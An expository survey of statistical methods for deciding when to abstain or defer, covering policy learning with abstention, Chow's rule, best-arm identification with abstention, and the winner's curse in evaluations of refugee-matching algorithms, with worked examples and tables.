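Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use disagreement between policies to decide where to defer. Their data record each person's characteristics, which of two treatments that person received, and an outcome between 0 and 1. The team chooses a class of allowed policies, such as decision trees with at most three levels. The method then works as follows:

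1. Split the data in half.
2. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value.
3. Keep every other policy whose estimated value is close to the leader's. The permitted gap is smaller for policies that make nearly the same decisions as the leader.
4. Turn each of these policies into one that decides where it agrees with the leader and defers where it doesn't.
5. On the second half, pick the deferring policy with the highest value, including a reward for deferring.

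Suppose two trees do almost equally well but disagree about patients over 70. We then can't tell from the data which treatment is better for those patients, so the method may choose treatments for the younger ones and defer on the rest.

Deferring earns the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus p, so it is worth slightly more than a coin toss. For a given person, let τ be the difference between the treatments' expected outcomes. A policy that picks the better treatment with probability q earns (2q − 1)|τ|/2 more than a coin toss, so deferring is better when

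(2q − 1)|τ|/2 < p.

If the treatments differ by 0.2 and the bonus is 0.05, deciding is worthwhile only with at least a 75% chance of being right. With a bonus of 0.01, a 55% chance is enough. With a bonus above 0.1, deferring is better even if the better treatment is certain. The method does not need to estimate τ or q for individuals, because it only compares the average results of whole policies.

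The guarantee compares the result with the best policy in the class that never defers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²).

Here n is the number of people, d measures how complex the policy class is, and κ is the smallest chance that anyone had of receiving either treatment. For ordinary policy learning, the corresponding bound shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Apart from the logarithm, halving the shortfall therefore takes twice as much data here, compared with four times as much in ordinary policy learning.

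The faster rate includes the bonus in the policy's value, so it is a real benefit only if deferring is worth that much, for example because a doctor takes over and does somewhat better than chance. If deferred patients get a random treatment instead, the guarantee returns to the ordinary rate. A small bonus also weakens the bound. With 10,000 people and p = 0.01, 1/(pn) equals 1/√n, so there is no speed-up.

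Sawarni and colleagues also use the method to improve on a baseline safely. They train policies with several bonuses, from 0 to 0.20, and replace every deferral with the baseline's decision. They then test the policies on separate data, starting with the smallest bonus, and adopt the first whose lower confidence bound on improvement is above zero. The bounds account for the number of policies tested. If no policy passes, they keep the baseline.

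Deferral can make this test more sensitive, because the estimated difference from the baseline is less noisy when a policy departs from it only in clear cases. In simulations with at least 1,000 people, the method improved on the baseline more often and by more than high-confidence policy improvement did, while keeping the rate of harmful choices at or below 5%. With 500 people or fewer, testing the single best policy without deferral worked better.

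### How the price of abstaining sets its frequency

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when a classifier should abstain. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of error is above c, so the value of c determines how often it abstains.

Suppose a classifier has a 2% chance of error on 70% of cases, 15% on another 20%, and 40% on the remaining 10%. If it abstains whenever its chance of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining, it abstains on 10% of cases at a penalty of 0.3, on 30% at 0.1, and on all of them at 0.01. At a penalty above 0.4, it never abstains.

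A team can instead fix how often the classifier abstains, but a quota doesn't adjust when more cases are hard. If the hardest cases grow from 10% to 20% of the total, a classifier with an abstention penalty of 0.3 abstains twice as often, while one with a 10% quota must decide half of the hard cases, with a 40% chance of error on each. A penalty suits a fallback whose capacity can grow, but a quota may be unavoidable when a few specialists handle every deferred case.

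For comparisons with a control, Roberts's *An Asymptotically Optimal Fixed Sample Size Procedure* assigns a loss to wrong decisions and to each observation instead of choosing error rates. Sawarni and colleagues show that if average outcomes might have shifted by up to *a* since the data were collected, preparing for the worst case is equivalent to giving a bonus of *a*/2 for deferring.

### Ending a search without a recommendation

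In best-arm identification, a team samples several options until it has enough evidence to name the best. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) describes a method that lets the team stop without naming one. The team sets a limit δ on the chance of a wrong recommendation and a limit α on the chance of abstaining. Both chances are averaged over the problems the team expects to face, and the method assumes that the options' true values come from known normal distributions.

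Near-ties account for most of the sampling. Telling two options apart takes a number of samples proportional to 1/x², where x is the gap between them. For small x, the chance that the top two are closer than x is about κx, where κ (unrelated to the κ above) measures how common near-ties are. Without abstention, the team can risk guessing on only about the closest fraction δ of problems, so it has to resolve gaps down to about δ/κ. Integrating κ/x² over all larger gaps gives an average number of samples roughly proportional to κ²/δ.

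With abstention, the team can give up on the closest fraction α + δ. The cost is then proportional to

κ²/(α + δ) × [1 + log((α + δ)/δ)].

The term in brackets is the extra evidence needed to keep errors rare among the problems the team does decide. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor when both limits are small. The table gives the formula's value with κ = 1, which shows how the required number of samples grows but does not estimate the actual number a team would need.

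| Abstention limit | 1% error limit | 0.1% error limit | 0.01% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 85 | 309 | 556 |
| 10% | 31 | 56 | 79 |

One method samples all the options equally, in growing batches, until one has a clear lead. If confirming the lead would take too many samples, the method usually picks no winner. Otherwise it tests the leader on fresh samples, so an option can't win on early luck alone.

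Allowing abstention saves little evaluation when the abstention limit is no larger than the error limit, or when the abstention limit must hold for every problem separately. In the second case, a team may abstain at most, say, 10% of the time even on the hardest problem, so it can't save its abstentions for near-ties. The amount of evaluation needed is then multiplied by 1 − α, a reduction of only 10% in this example.

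These savings also depend on treating all errors as equally serious. As in the A/B tests, a team that can switch versions for free may pick either option in a near-tie. Abstaining is more useful when switching is expensive or when a wrong recommendation does harm regardless of how close the options are.

### Evaluations that find a gain where none exists

The option to return no winner is useless if the evaluation always shows an improvement. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimate a model from data, use it to choose better decisions, and report the benefit. In 53 of them, the reported benefit was a model's prediction of what would have happened under the new decisions, and in 35 it was the same model that had chosen those decisions. Only nine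 papers reported confidence intervals for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the decisions having been optimised.

Using a second model trained on separate data removes the chance errors that the two models don't share, but both can make the same systematic mistake. Bastani and colleagues give an example with unlimited, noise-free data. A drug's benefit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose goes from zero to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the full dose. A straight line through the origin fits this almost perfectly, with an average squared error of about 0.003. Because the line keeps rising, its highest predicted benefit is 0.995 at the full dose, where the true benefit is zero. Fitting the line to a new sample would give the same false prediction.

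They then tested for the problem in a simulation of refugee matching, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to places where they are likely to find work. The simulation had 43 locations and resembled an American setting Kirk Bansak and colleagues studied in 2018. A refugee's chance of employment depended on personal traits and on the location, but no location suited some people better than others. Since every location was full, no assignment could raise average employment. The 2018 method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching ranged from 22% to 75%.

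The simulation shows that the evaluation can produce a large apparent gain where none exists, though the gains estimated from the real data may still be genuine. A standard alternative, inverse probability weighting, uses only people whose actual location matches the one the new policy would choose, and gives more weight to those whose match was less likely. It needs no model of the outcomes and is unbiased if the original assignments were random with known probabilities. But with 43 locations, few people match, so the estimate is very noisy.

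In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), Bansak, Paulson and colleagues applied this check to the original American data, where 33.7% of refugees had found work. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated gain, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Weighting combined with a model | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
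| The same, with match rates estimated for each location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The estimates provide no evidence that the winner's curse produced the original figure, but they are too imprecise to rule out a substantial overstatement. A gate that required the whole interval to be above zero would have adopted the algorithm under the third method and kept the old process under the other two. A team therefore has to choose its method before seeing the results, or it will be selecting an evaluation by its result. Such a gate would also reject many good policies. With the first method's standard error of about 7.4 points, a true gain of 10 points would pass only about 27% of the time.

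A randomised trial has since found a smaller benefit in Switzerland. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, compared the algorithm's recommendations with ones that approximated the existing procedure for 2,000 refugee cases. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33) from 22.3%, or about 10% in relative terms. The gain was 3.9 points among people placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

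The trial can't show how far the earlier estimates were inflated, because it used a different measure of employment and because strict quotas and limited personal data left the algorithm less room to improve placements. It does show that a strict gate based on a very noisy evaluation could have discarded a useful method.

### Whole decisions, single cases or more data

A team with an uncertain result can reject the whole change, adopt it only for the cases where it clearly helps, or collect more data. PACE and TRUST reject whole edits, and the fallback to one sample in best-of-n sampling also applies to every question at once. SPIBB and the method of Sawarni and colleagues accept or reject changes case by case.

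The best design depends on whether the change affects everyone in the same way. Suppose a change affects two equal-sized groups, and the test measures its effect in each group with a standard error of 2 points. The team can test the average effect once at the 5% level, or test each group at the 2.5% level and adopt the change only in groups where it passes. The table shows the average true gain across everyone.

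| Design | Effect of +3 in both groups | Effect of +6 in one group and −4 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| One decision for everyone | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| A decision for each group | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| One decision, four times the data | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| A decision for each group, four times the data | 2.6 | 3.0 |

When the effect is the same in every group, deciding separately for each group wastes evidence, because each group's test is noisier and has a stricter threshold. When the effects differ, a single decision for everyone gains little even with four times the data, because at best it adopts a change that helps by 1 point on average.

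Collecting more data is most useful when the result is unclear but the true effect could still be large. If all the plausible effects are close to zero, more testing mainly shows that the decision hardly matters. More data also won't help if the evaluation is biased, as in the drug dose example.

Deciding case by case also requires the team to identify the relevant groups before seeing the test results. Otherwise, it may pick groups in which the change did well by luck. The team then has to keep both versions running and send each case to the right one. This is straightforward for a medical treatment or a choice between two models, but it may be impractical when an agent edits its own memory or tools, because the two versions could soon diverge.
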